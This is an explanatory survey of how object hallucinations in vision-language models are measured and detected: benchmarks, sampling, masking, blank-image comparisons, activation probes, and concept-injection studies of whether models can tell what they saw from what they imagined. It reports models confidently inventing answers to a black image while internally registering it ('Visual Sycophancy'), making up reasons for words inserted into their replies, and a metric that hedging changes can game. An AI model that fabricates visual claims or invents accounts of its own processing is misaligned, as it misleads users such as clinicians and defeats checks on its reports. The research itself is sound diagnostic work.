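Suppose a photograph contains a man, a bench and a dog, and a model writes: "A man sits on a bench beside a dog, with a bicycle behind them. There are no cars, and a poster on the wall shows a horse."

| Mention | In the annotations? | Does the caption claim it is there? | CHAIR's count | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
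| Man, bench, dog | Yes | Yes | Correct | No |
| Bicycle | No | Yes | Invented | Yes |
| Cars | No | No, it denies it | Invented | No |
| Horse | No | No, only a picture of one | Invented | No |

CHAIR's object rate is 3 ÷ 6 = 50%. But the caption claims only four objects and gets one wrong, a rate of 25%.

In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) collected 25,497 object mentions from five VLMs' captions and had GPT-4o judge from the text whether each caption claimed that the object was present. The CHAIR metric counted about half of the mentions without such a claim as hallucinations. This hardly affected LLaVA-1.5, an older model that invented 28.2% of the objects it claimed to see. The four newer models invented 5.7% to 8.9%, and they more often hedged, said objects were absent, or described pictures within pictures. For these models, 28% to 37% of the hallucinations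 CHAIR counted were not claims that an object was present. A developer could improve such a model's score by training it to hedge less, without making it more accurate.

POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses yes/no questions such as "Is there a bicycle in the image?", so the tester doesn't have to interpret a caption. Some questions are about objects in the picture and some are about absent ones, and the tester counts the correct answers. Since the tester picks the objects, POPE doesn't show what a model would invent unprompted. A good score also doesn't show that the model generally relies on the picture. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, ran POPE on nine open VLMs, which all scored between 79.5% and 88.5%. When given a black picture and a wider mix of questions, the same models invented answers between 1.1% and 99.4% of the time.

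Later measures fix some of these faults. AMBER (2023) also covers attributes and relations, such as a dog's colour or whether it is under the bench. THRONE (2024) uses a language model to judge whether a caption implies that an object exists. In the tests by Hsu and colleagues, it handled plain denials well but miscounted about half of all mentions that did not claim an object existed, because it often took hedges and depictions as claims. These measures have not displaced CHAIR, and researchers still use its labels to train and test many hallucination detectors.

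All of these measures need a list of what the picture contains. A clinic could use them to compare models on X-rays that radiologists have already labelled, but not to check a model's report on a new patient's X-ray.

### Why models state what they expect

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one well-known detail in images of familiar things. They gave birds a third leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, removed a piece from a chessboard's starting position, and added a row to a Sudoku grid. They then asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

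The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average counting accuracy was 17.05% on the altered pictures overall and 1.01% on those of birds with an extra leg. About 76% of all answers, or roughly nine in ten of the mistakes, matched the number that the ordinary version of the object would have. A model that was just bad at counting would have made more varied errors.

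This tests grounding directly, because the relevant part of the picture changed and the answer usually didn't. It also casts doubt on the perfect score for the unaltered pictures, since a model that answers "two" for a bird with three legs may not have counted the legs of the ordinary bird either.

A strong expectation can outweigh good evidence. Suppose a model's training makes two legs 99 times as likely as three for a bird, and the image tokens are 20 times as likely if the pictured bird has three legs than if it has two. The combined odds are 99 to 20 in favor of two legs, so the model would give "two" a probability of about 83%. VLMs don't necessarily combine evidence exactly this way, but training does little to correct this reliance on expectation, because nearly every bird in a real photograph has two legs. The same reliance could make a model place the heart on the left in an X-ray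 of one of the few patients whose heart is on the right.

Further tests by Vo and colleagues support this explanation. Changing the resolution made little difference, so shrinking the picture isn't the main cause. Printing the subject's name in the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 percentage points. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that a model recognises the scene and then reports what usually goes with it. With longer reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell.

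The expectation can also come from the image itself. In tests with newly drawn grids, where the number of dots or tally marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell, the models often gave the number that would have continued the pattern. That answer is based on the image, but on the other cells rather than the one in question.

All five models are now old. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles model scores, lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro first on this benchmark with 83.6%, which would still mean about one wrong answer in six. The listing is second-hand and doesn't describe how the test was run, so it is only weak evidence that the best current models do far better than 17%.

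### Asking several times

The simplest live check is to ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Wording varies from answer to answer, so researchers first group the answers by meaning and then compute what they call semantic entropy:

semantic entropy = − sum over meanings of (share of answers) × log₂(share of answers)

Suppose a model answers a question about a nodule ten times. It places the nodule in the right lung five times and in the left lung three times, and reports no nodule twice. The semantic entropy is 1.49 bits. If all ten answers place the nodule in the right lung, however they are worded, the entropy is 0. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

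Repeated sampling can miss errors that a model makes consistently. A model that expects dogs to have four legs may answer "four" all ten times, even when the dog in the picture doesn't. Repeated sampling did poorly in tests by Miah and colleagues, but those tests measured whether the picture suited the question, so they are only a rough guide to how well the method would detect a single invented object.

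A similar check uses the probabilities from a single answer, so it needs no extra requests. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) computed the entropy of the model's prediction at each object word. This separated invented objects from real ones with an average AUC of 71.9% across six open VLMs. The method requires the probability of every possible next word, which commercial interfaces often don't provide in full.

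### Covering or replacing part of the picture

A more direct check is to hide the part of the picture that a statement is about. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, automate this for each object word in a caption:

1. At every layer, the software records how the model spreads its attention over the image tokens when it predicts the word.
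2. It finds the two neighbouring layers between which this attention moves the most.
3. It takes the attention map from just before the jump and paints the most attended 30% of the picture grey.
4. It runs the model again and measures how far the probability of the same word falls.

The larger the fall, the more the word seems to depend on what was under the grey patch.

This turned out to be a weak signal. A small classifier that used only the probabilities before and after masking had the AUCs in the second row below. The first row uses the original probability on its own, without any masking:

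| Signal, on COCO captions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word | 71.5% | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| Probabilities before and after masking | 72.8% | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| Movement of attention between layers | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Masking and attention movement together | 87.4% | 82.6% | 87.1% |

So masking improved on the plain probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, and on one model it did worse. This is probably because models infer objects from their surroundings. If a model reports a nonexistent fork because the image contains a plate, covering the plate will make "fork" less likely, just as it would if the fork were real.

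Replacing the region gives clearer evidence than covering it, because the picture still looks complete and the model has no grey patch to react to. To check a statement about a nodule in the right lung, a tester could paste in a clear right lung from a similar X-ray and ask again. A grounded statement should disappear. The pictures with extra legs are a test of this kind. The visible join between the two X-rays may also affect the answer, so it is worth making a control copy in which the pasted lung has a nodule too. An invented pacemaker has no region to replace, but the tester can replace the part of the chest where it would be.

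### Comparing a clear picture with a degraded one

Blanking the whole picture takes less work than finding the right region. Hong and Quan measure how far the model's predictions move when a black image replaces the real one. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible next words of p(word, clear picture) × ln [ p(word, clear picture) ÷ p(word, black picture) ]

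With the X-ray, a model might give "right" a probability of 0.70 and "left" 0.30. If replacing the X-ray with a black picture changes these to 0.65 and 0.35, the divergence is 0.006. If it changes them to 0.10 and 0.90, the divergence is 1.03. The researchers average the divergence over the 30% of words where it is largest and treat an average above 1.0 as a sign that the answer depends on the picture.

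When two annotators compared answers given with and without the real picture, the score separated changed or missing answers from unchanged ones with an AUC of 74.9%. It predicted correctness only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 56%, because a model can depend heavily on a picture and still misread it, or answer an easy question correctly without relying on it. Still, keeping only the highest-scoring half of the answers raised accuracy by an average of 4.1 percentage points.

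Developers also use this comparison while a model is writing. In contrastive decoding, the software scores each possible next word with the clear picture and with a degraded one, and favours words that the clear picture makes more likely. This takes two runs of the model for every word.

A blank-picture check can't detect that a model inferred a fork from a plate, because blanking the picture removes the plate and the model then stops predicting the fork. Chen and colleagues use this effect to sort hallucinations by source. They give the model its own caption with a grey picture and check whether it still predicts the invented object. If it does, the hallucination comes from language. Otherwise, something in the real picture contributed, and a blank-picture check would wrongly count the object as grounded.

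### Noticing a blank picture and answering anyway

Comparing outputs can show that the picture made no difference, but not where in the model its influence was lost. Hong and Quan try to locate this with 1,000 questions and nine open VLMs, which gives 9,000 pairs of model and question. For each pair they replace the picture with a black one and apply up to three tests:

- Do sentences such as "The image is completely black" become at least 4.5 times as likely per token?
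- Does the KL score for the answer exceed 1.0?
- Does the model refuse or report the black picture, or does it answer as if it could see?

| Result | Their name for it | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about a black picture hardly gain | Perceptual Blindness | 5.6% |
| They gain, but the predictions for the answer barely move | Language Shortcut | 18.6% |
| Both change, but the model makes up an answer | Visual Sycophancy | 28.1% |
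| Both change, and the model refuses or reports the black picture | Robust Refusal | 47.8% |

They also trained a probe at every layer to tell black pictures from real ones. For every model, the probe at the best layer was at least 99% accurate. They measured this accuracy across all the questions put to a model, including those it declined to answer, and not separately on the 28.1%. Still, such high accuracy makes it unlikely that those models invented answers because the missing picture had left no trace in their activations. Of 25 invented answers on which two annotators agreed, 20 contained no sign that anything was wrong with the picture.

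The probe results also undermine the label "Perceptual Blindness". Most of the cases given that label came from one model, Molmo2-4B, and the paper attributes them to a failure of the encoder. Yet a probe separated black from real pictures in Molmo2-4B's activations with more than 99% accuracy from the first layer on. The information had reached the language model, but the model's sentences about the picture didn't reflect it. A black frame is very easy to tell from a photograph, so this result doesn't show that the activations would contain information about a small nodule.

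The 28.1% is sensitive to the cut-off for the KL score. The share falls from 35.8% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 14.7% at 2.0. Earlier versions of the paper gave 75.9%, which readers may still come across. The last test in those versions compared the probability of the model's own response with that of a fixed refusal. A model nearly always assigns its own wording a higher probability, even when that wording is a refusal, so the test counted 4,299 refusals as made-up answers.

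Models differed widely from the average. The share of made-up answers of this kind was 71.8% for Pixtral-12B and 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The share rose with model size in two families, from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. It was close to zero for the newer Qwen3-VL models at both sizes tested. Hong and Quan suspect a change in the later stages of training, but can't confirm this from their data.

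### Text habits or a false picture

*Mirage Probes* tries to detect ungrounded answers from a model's activations when the model has received the picture. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question four times, and the model being tested answered every version with and without the picture. If the two answers to a version agreed and used similar words, the researchers labelled the answer given with the picture as a mirage. If the model said without the picture that it couldn't tell, they labelled the answer given with the picture as grounded. They left out all other cases. When versions of one question received both labels, they took one of each as a matched pair, with the same picture and almost the same question.

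The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on matched pairs from VQA-RAD, the benchmark of questions about medical scans. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the classifier reads | Ovis2.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the answer only | 61.9% | 59.1% |
| Activations with the picture | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| Activations with the picture minus those without it | 97.4% | 96.0% |

The difference probe in the last row needs matched pairs only for training. To check a new answer, an operator would run the same question with and without the picture and subtract one set of activations from the other. The probe could therefore work as a live detector, using roughly twice the compute of a normal answer.

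The near-perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The researchers made the labels by comparing the answers with and without the picture, and the difference probe reads activations from the same two conditions. If the model refuses to answer without the picture, the probe may simply be detecting the refusal. An operator who has already generated both answers could compare them directly, without a probe or access to the activations. The samples are also small, with 98 matched examples for Ovis and 222 for Qwen. On two other benchmarks, Qwen's difference probe reached only 79.4% and 76.2%.

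The labels are a behavioural proxy for grounding. If a model correctly reads "right lung" from an X-ray but would have guessed the same without it, this procedure still labels the answer as a mirage. An observer can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it used the X-ray, so the probe learns to predict how the model behaves when the image is missing, which is related to grounding but not the same thing.

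*Mirage Probes* proposes that ungrounded answers arise in two ways. In one, the model answers from text habits and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms false visual content internally and answers as if it had seen it. The main evidence is a contrast between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage labels needed their picture, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro. The researchers also measured how much the question's text raises the probability of the correct answer:

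PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The average for Ovis was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. If these are natural logarithms, the text typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro but a third less likely on VQA-RAD. Text clues therefore seem a poor explanation for the VQA-RAD mirages, and false visual content remains a possible one.

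Other results in the paper fit this less well. If the two kinds of mirage had been confusing the probes, training only on questions that can't be answered without the picture should have raised accuracy, but it stayed near 60%. The researchers also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder or the projector, so any false picture would have to form inside the language model. They present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. Testing it would require changing the suspected activations and checking whether the answers change. If the hypothesis holds, removing leaky questions from benchmarks and training data would prevent only the answers that come from text patterns.

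### Detectors of invented objects

Many detectors read a model's activations or attention at each object word it writes. SVAR sums the attention from the word to the image tokens, which should be lower for an invented object. PAS sums the attention from the word to the caption's earlier words, which should be higher for an invented object. GLSim compares the word's vector with those of the image patches and the prompt, and Internal Confidence measures how well the image tokens alone predict the word.

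Chen and colleagues compared these with a rule that ignores both the picture and the caption's content. It scores each object by how far into the caption it appears. Models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and to invent things later on. These are the AUCs on 5,000 COCO photographs:

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Average of six VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the caption | 84.7% | 74.2% | 72.7% | 80.5% |
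| Entropy of the prediction | 73.4% | 68.5% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Internal Confidence | 78.6% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 76.2% |
| GLSim | 83.5% | 64.7% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| PAS | 84.0% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| SVAR | 81.1% | 79.3% | 76.2% | 81.3% |

On average, the best detector beat the position rule by less than one percentage point. Some detectors appear to measure position themselves. Deleting the sentences before an object in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions lowered the object's suspicion score, and position explained about 93% of the drop for SVAR and 98% for PAS. When the prompt asked for the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations moved towards the start of the captions and both detectors did little better than guessing. Both also worked almost as well when a grey picture replaced the real one, so they can't have been checking the caption against the picture. Internal Confidence and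 prediction entropy did respond to the grey picture.

When Hsu and colleagues compared real and invented objects at matching positions, PAS fell to chance on all five of their models, but a trained probe on the hidden states kept an AUC of 76% to 89%. However, much of what such probes detect may be the wording of the caption. With thresholds that flagged 10% of real objects, the hidden-state probe caught 69% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's hallucinations, while a probe on a language model that read only the caption caught 54%.

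#### The newest methods

The attention-movement method by Wen and colleagues is among the strongest recent detectors on captions. It applies the same KL formula as before to attention instead of words. If a model splits its attention 50–50 between two regions at one layer and 60–40 at the next, the divergence is 0.02. If the split changes to 90–10 instead, the divergence is 0.37. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention moved more for invented objects than for real ones in the middle layers. A small network takes all 31 divergences from a 32-layer model as input, together with the masking result. Using only the largest divergence lowered the AUC on LLaVA-1.5 from 88.0% to 72.7%.

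Its lead over other methods is hard to judge. Wen and colleagues did not compare it with word position, which reached 84.7% on LLaVA-1.5 in the other study. They report an AUC of 52.9% for GLSim on that model's captions, whereas Chen and colleagues measured 83.5% on the same kind of data. The two teams' figures for SVAR agree to within a point, so the gap probably comes from how each team set up GLSim, and a poor setup could exaggerate the new detector's lead.

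*HaloProbe* (2026) uses one network to assess a word from internal and external features, and another to adjust the result for the word's position and how often it has already appeared. The paper reports an AUC more than 3 points above SVAR's on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it takes SVAR's figure from an earlier publication and tests HaloProbe on a separate set of 500 photographs. *TruthLens* (2026) builds on the observation that real and invented objects are easy to separate in the hidden states but much less so in the output probabilities. It fine-tunes the model on a small labelled set so that the probabilities also separate them.

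A model's hidden states can also supplement its answer to a follow-up question about whether an object is in the image. *CLOSE* (2026) combines them with the model's yes/no answer. At an equal number of refusals on COCO, this kept 324 real objects that the yes/no answer alone would have rejected, but rejected 302 that it would have kept. Overall, the combination therefore kept only 22 more real objects and refused 22 more invented ones.

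*HALP* (2026) predicts the risk of a hallucination before the model has written anything, with an AUC of up to 93% on models including Gemma 3 12B. An operator could use this score to decide which requests to send to a person. The score can't show which statement is false, because it is the same for every object in a caption. When Hsu and colleagues used it to judge individual mentions of objects at a 10% false positive rate, it caught only 14% to 23% of the hallucinations.

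#### New pictures, new models and denials

A detector trained on one collection loses accuracy on another. Wen and colleagues trained theirs on POPE and tested it on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs, then did the reverse. Across three VLMs, the AUC was 4.5 to 10.2 percentage points lower than when training and test data came from the same collection. Moving from questions about objects to questions about relations was harder, with a detector trained on POPE reaching 66.4% on AMBER's relation questions.

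The operator has to retrain a probe for each new VLM, using labelled examples from that model, because the vectors of two models have different lengths and meanings. The method itself may also work less well on another model. GLSim, for example, had AUCs of 83.5%, 64.7% and 80.2% on three models.

Medical reports would also be difficult to check because they are full of denials and hedges, such as "no pleural effusion" and "possible nodule". Hsu and colleagues found that every detector they tested flagged some mentions that did not assert that something was present. Detectors that score individual mentions flagged 14% to 80% of them. SVAR flagged at least 97% of denials on all five models. Adding examples of such mentions to the training data fixed most of these errors for LLaVA-1.5. The four newer models needed five to ten times as many examples, and their detectors then missed more real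 hallucinations. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one probe's detection rate fell from 64% to 51%.

False alarms make up a large share of the hidden-state probe's flags because the newer models invent few objects. In 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 63 would be inventions, 887 would be real objects and 50 would make no claim. Without the extra training, the probe would flag about 43 of the inventions, 89 of the real objects and 30 of the mentions that make no claim, so only 27% of its flags would be correct.

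### Output checks or internal checks

| Check | Access | Extra cost | Works best on | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask several times | Answers | About ten requests | Guesses that vary | Expectations the model repeats |
| Replace the relevant part | Answers, and someone to edit the picture | One or more requests per statement | Statements about a known place | Anything nobody thought to test |
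| Blank the whole picture | Answers, or probabilities for a finer score | One request | Answers from text habits | Details inferred from the surroundings, and misreadings |
| Attention sums (SVAR, PAS) | The model's attention | Almost none | Ordinary captions | Inventions early in the answer |
| Trained probe | Activations, and labelled examples from the same model | Almost none after training | Objects like those in its training data | New kinds of object or error |
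| Attention movement with masking | Attention, probabilities and labelled examples | One more run per object | Invented objects in captions | Relations, and data unlike the training set |

Users of commercial models are mostly limited to the checks in the first three rows. The results of those checks are also easier to interpret, because they show how changing the input affects the answer. A probe shows only that an answer resembles earlier answers that turned out to be invented.

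Probes need far less computation per statement, so someone who runs an open model can use one to decide which statements to check further. Combining signals helps. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, Chen and colleagues raised the AUC from 83% for position alone to 89% by adding all seven detectors they studied, including the two weak ones that use only output probabilities. A clinic could then replace part of the X-ray for the few statements with the highest scores, and for any statement that would change a patient's treatment.

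Detectors of invented objects miss false denials. If a model writes "no nodule is visible" about an X-ray that shows a nodule, it has invented no object, and a detector that has learned to ignore denials will pass the sentence. A tester can check such a statement by replacing the X-ray with a copy that has a nodule pasted in and asking again. If the model still reports no nodule, its first answer is not evidence that the patient's lungs are clear.

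## Asking the model whether it saw or imagined something

Asking the model whether it saw the nodule or only supposed it was there would be easier than pasting a nodule into an X-ray. The question relies on what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell what came through the senses from what the mind generated. For a model, this means telling what the input supplied from what its own processing added. Any current VLM will answer such a question fluently, but it is hard to find out whether the answer is true.

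### Why the experimenter has to know the answer

Language models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe their own thoughts. A model can therefore write a convincing account of its internal state without consulting that state at all. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, counts a self-report as introspection only if it meets four conditions:

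- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, and would change if that state changed.
- The dependence is internal, so the model isn't just rereading its own earlier words.
- The model registers the state before putting it into words.

A model that calls itself a language model meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, because training may have taught it the phrase. The fourth condition excludes a subtler case, in which an experimenter pushes a model's activations towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the push makes "love" the most likely next word. The answer is correct even if nothing in the model registered the push beforehand.

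If a model says it saw a nodule, nobody has an independent record to compare with the claim. Concept injection creates one, because the experimenter chooses what to put into the activations. Lindsey's version works like this:

1. Record the activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a direction that stands for bread.
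2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On some trials, add the bread direction at one layer while the model processes the question and writes its answer. On the others, add nothing.

The prompt is the same in both kinds of trial, so its words can't reveal the injection.

### Injected "thoughts" in text

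Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1. A trial counted as a success if the model said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before writing the concept's name. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. With nothing injected, none of the models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials.

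The model usually didn't report weak injections. When the injection was very strong, the concept took over the answer, and the model sometimes claimed to perceive it. With "dust" injected, Opus 4.1 wrote "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", although it had received only text. Even correct reports included details such as how intense the thought felt. Lindsey couldn't check these details and suspects the model may have made them up.

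The model also did much better when told about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 responses hinted at the injected concept. A model that does well when warned about injected thoughts may not report them usefully in ordinary use.

A second experiment comes closer to reality monitoring. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated word, such as "bread", at the positions of that sentence. The model had to name the word it was thinking about in one version and copy the sentence exactly in the other. All the models did both far more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The injected word had therefore not overwritten the text. But each question specified which source to use, so the model never had to decide where content had come from. Removing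 the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt also made the Opus models much worse at the task.

Lindsey also had the model read a sentence, then filled in its reply with a random word, again "bread" in one example. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey injected the bread direction into the model's activations at the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for it. Its judgement about its own past output evidently drew on its earlier activations, which is a form of internal access, but the experimenter could deceive it by changing those activations.

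### A picture and a "thought" at the same time

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues brought this method to VLMs, where the model can confuse an injected concept with something in a picture. They scale each injection to the activation it changes:

h ← h + α × ‖h‖ × v

Here h is the activation vector for one token at one layer, ‖h‖ is its length, v is a unit vector in the concept's direction, and α is the relative strength. At layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B, the activation vectors at the start of the answer have an average length of about 51,600, so α = 0.2 adds a vector of length about 10,300.

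In the prompt, the team tells the model that a researcher may inject thoughts, that some trials have no injection, and that an injected thought is separate from the image. The model then fills in three fields. SEEN takes one word for the main object in the picture, INJECTED takes yes or no, and THOUGHT takes one word for the injected concept. In the basic test, the picture is plain grey, and the team injects one of 150 concepts, such as a dog or a piano, only at the tokens where the model writes its answer. A report is fully correct if it has "yes" under INJECTED, the right concept under THOUGHT, and a different word under SEEN.

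Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 44.7% of these trials and gave a fully correct report in 34.7%. It raised three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection. The team chose the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, but the rate was still 33.0% on the other 100.

Several simpler explanations could produce a figure like this, and the team tested the main ones:

- The model might react to any disturbance. Random directions of the same strength produced no reports of an injection.
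- Injection might make the model say yes to everything. It changed none of the model's answers to 100 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.
- The injection might simply push the model to write the concept's name. When the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts, Gemma-3-27B wrote the exact concept in 3.3% of trials, compared with 31.3% under the original prompt.

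No other model passed the last control. In the following table, "named" means a fully correct report with the exact word:

| Model | Reported an injected concept | Reported a random direction | Named the concept | Wrote it as the first word that came to mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0% | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0.7% | 21.3% |
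| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Did not follow the prompt |

Qwen3-VL-8B reported an injection more often than Gemma-3-27B but could almost never name it. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more total parameters than Gemma-3-27B, though it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. The six models differ in too many ways for the study to isolate what gave Gemma-3-27B this ability.

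### When a "thought" turns into a sight

When the team injected the concept more strongly, Gemma-3-27B listed it under SEEN more often and did not report it more reliably as a thought. Although the picture was plain grey, the model listed the concept under SEEN in 22.7% of trials at α = 0.2 and 51% at 0.4, up from none at 0.1. People, too, may take an imagined image for a real one if it is vivid enough.

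The grey picture also made the task easier. When the picture showed an unrelated object, the model usually named that object correctly, but its reports of an injection fell from 44.7% to 15.3% and its fully correct reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7% (four of 150 trials). Real photographs had the same effect as generated ones. Injecting at layer 33 was more robust, with the model reporting both sources correctly in about 9% of trials. In one of these, it reported seeing a laptop and having an injected thought about an airplane. When the injected concept matched the picture, the model nearly always reported seeing the object but rarely reported it as a thought too.

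LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern. Its rate of correct reports rose from 6.7% with a grey picture to 16.0% with a picture of an object, perhaps because it then listed the real object in the SEEN field. With a grey picture, it listed the injected concept in that field in 48.7% of trials.

Models also mistook pictures for injected thoughts. InternVL3.5-8B reported an injected thought for all 150 pictures of objects, though the team had injected nothing. The reported thoughts were associations with the picture, such as "ripe" for an apple. When the team reworded the prompt, Gemma-3-27B made the same mistake on 93% of such pictures, giving "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Its very low false-alarm rate therefore holds only for certain wordings of the question.

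Other changes in wording mattered just as much. Without the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image, fully correct reports fell to 10.0% and the model listed the concept as seen in 65% of trials. Putting the INJECTED field before SEEN reduced correct reports to zero, as did an adapted version of the introduction Lindsey used.

#### Entering through the picture

A concept that enters where image information normally enters is harder still to recognise as foreign. For this test, the team built each direction from the model's activations for a picture of the concept, instead of from a sentence about it. These are selected results for Gemma-3-27B with a grey picture:

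| Where the direction enters | Strength α | Concept listed as seen | Any injection reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, layer 26 | 1.0 | 43.3% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 5 | 0.4 | 62.0% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21 | 0.2 | 46.7% | 0% |
| Image tokens, layer 21, random direction | 0.8 | 0% | 46.0% |
| Answer tokens, layer 37 | 0.2 | 22.7% | 44.7% |

At the strengths that worked at layer 21, the model listed the concept as seen in 47% to 49% of trials and reported an injection in at most 2%. The rows differ in layer and strength as well as position, so position may not explain all of the difference.

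The trials with a random direction show that the model can report a disturbance at the image tokens. It did so in up to 46% of those trials, but almost never when the injected direction resembled a pizza. Many adversarial images also move an encoder's vectors towards a meaningful target. If they affect the model as these injections do, asking it whether the content seems foreign would rarely expose the attack. The study did not test this with adversarial images.

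#### The same injections in ordinary captions

The team then asked Gemma-3-27B for one-sentence captions of 108 COCO photographs, this time without mentioning thoughts. For each photograph, they chose a concept that the annotators hadn't marked in it. Without an injection, no caption mentioned the concept. When they injected it at the answer tokens, 5% of captions mentioned it at α = 0.2 and 42% at α = 0.4. When they injected its visual direction at the image tokens, 87% of captions mentioned it.

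Questions such as "Is there a pizza in the image?" gave a very different result. The model answered yes for 7% of the photographs without an injection and for 12% to 19% with one. Injecting random directions or unrelated concepts had about the same effect. A test with only yes/no questions, such as POPE, would have missed nearly all of the change.

The team asked for captions and yes/no answers separately, so the contrast may not carry over to checking a caption by asking a follow-up yes/no question about each object in it. In an ordinary follow-up, the model also has its own caption in its context, including the invented pizza, which could push it towards yes.

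### Locating the failure inside the model

A model may fail to report an injected concept for at least two reasons. It may hold the concept as a thought but not report it, or it may already have assigned the concept to the picture. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to separate these by adding a second direction at layer 45, after the injection. To build it, they sorted trials that all contained an injection by how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" under INJECTED, then subtracted the average activations of the lower half from those of the upper half. They tested this "report direction" on concepts they hadn't used to build it.

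Under the prompt that put INJECTED first, the model had reported no injections. With the report direction added, it reported an injection in 80% of trials and gave a fully correct report in 38.7%. The added direction contains nothing about any particular concept, so the correct concept names must have come from information already in the model. The model gave one false alarm on 12 neutral pictures, which are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely.

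With the introduction adapted from Lindsey, the same direction raised the share of yes answers to 39%, but fully correct reports reached only 2.7%. The model still listed the concept as seen in 49% of trials. It seems to have treated the concept as part of the picture, and encouraging it to report thoughts didn't change that. Under the standard prompt, the direction mostly did harm, raising the false alarm rate to 83%, with invented thoughts such as "apple" and "happiness".

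A separate experiment looked for the point at which a real picture starts to suppress thought reports. The team gave the model a photograph and an injected concept, then replaced the activations of all 256 image tokens with those of a grey picture from a chosen layer onwards:

| Grey activations from | Fully correct reports |
|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 32.7% |
| Layer 15 | 33.3% |
| Layer 25 or later | 0.7% to 2.7% |
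| No photograph at any layer | 34.7% |

Replacing the picture by layer 15 worked as well as never showing it. Replacing it from layer 25 was too late, so the parts of the model that produce the answer must get the damaging information from the image tokens between those layers. After a late replacement, the model listed the injected concept as seen in 69% to 77% of trials. One explanation is that the early layers create a placeholder for an object in the picture, which the injected concept fills once the picture's own content is gone. The experiment doesn't measure this placeholder directly.

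This result matters in practice even to users of commercial models, for whom activations at layer 15 or 25 mean little. The model's answer about where a concept came from depends on processing that happened well before it began to answer, so asking a better question at the end may not correct a mistake.

### How far injection resembles a natural hallucination

An injected concept has no cause in the text or the picture, so it may clash with everything around it. A natural hallucination usually fits its surroundings, like a fork that a model infers from a plate. If Gemma-3-27B succeeds by detecting a mismatch between a concept and its context, its self-reports may work less well on natural hallucinations than on injected concepts.

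The model might instead handle its own, milder associations better than an injection of α = 0.2, which adds a large, abrupt change at a single layer and never occurred in training. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues present their results as a possible route to hallucination, but leave open whether hallucinations arise that way without intervention. The concepts tested were all concrete and easy to picture, so the results may differ for a concept such as a diagnosis.

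A gentler method is to ask the model to imagine something in the prompt. In a further test, the team had Gemma-3-27B process the same sentence, "This is a photo of a Y", while telling it either to imagine an unrelated object or not to think about it. Between layers 37 and 61, the activations were closer to that object's direction under "imagine" for 95% to 99% of the objects. A VLM can therefore carry a trace of something it is "imagining" while it describes a picture. Researchers could use this to test source reports without injecting anything, although the prompt would name the imagined object.

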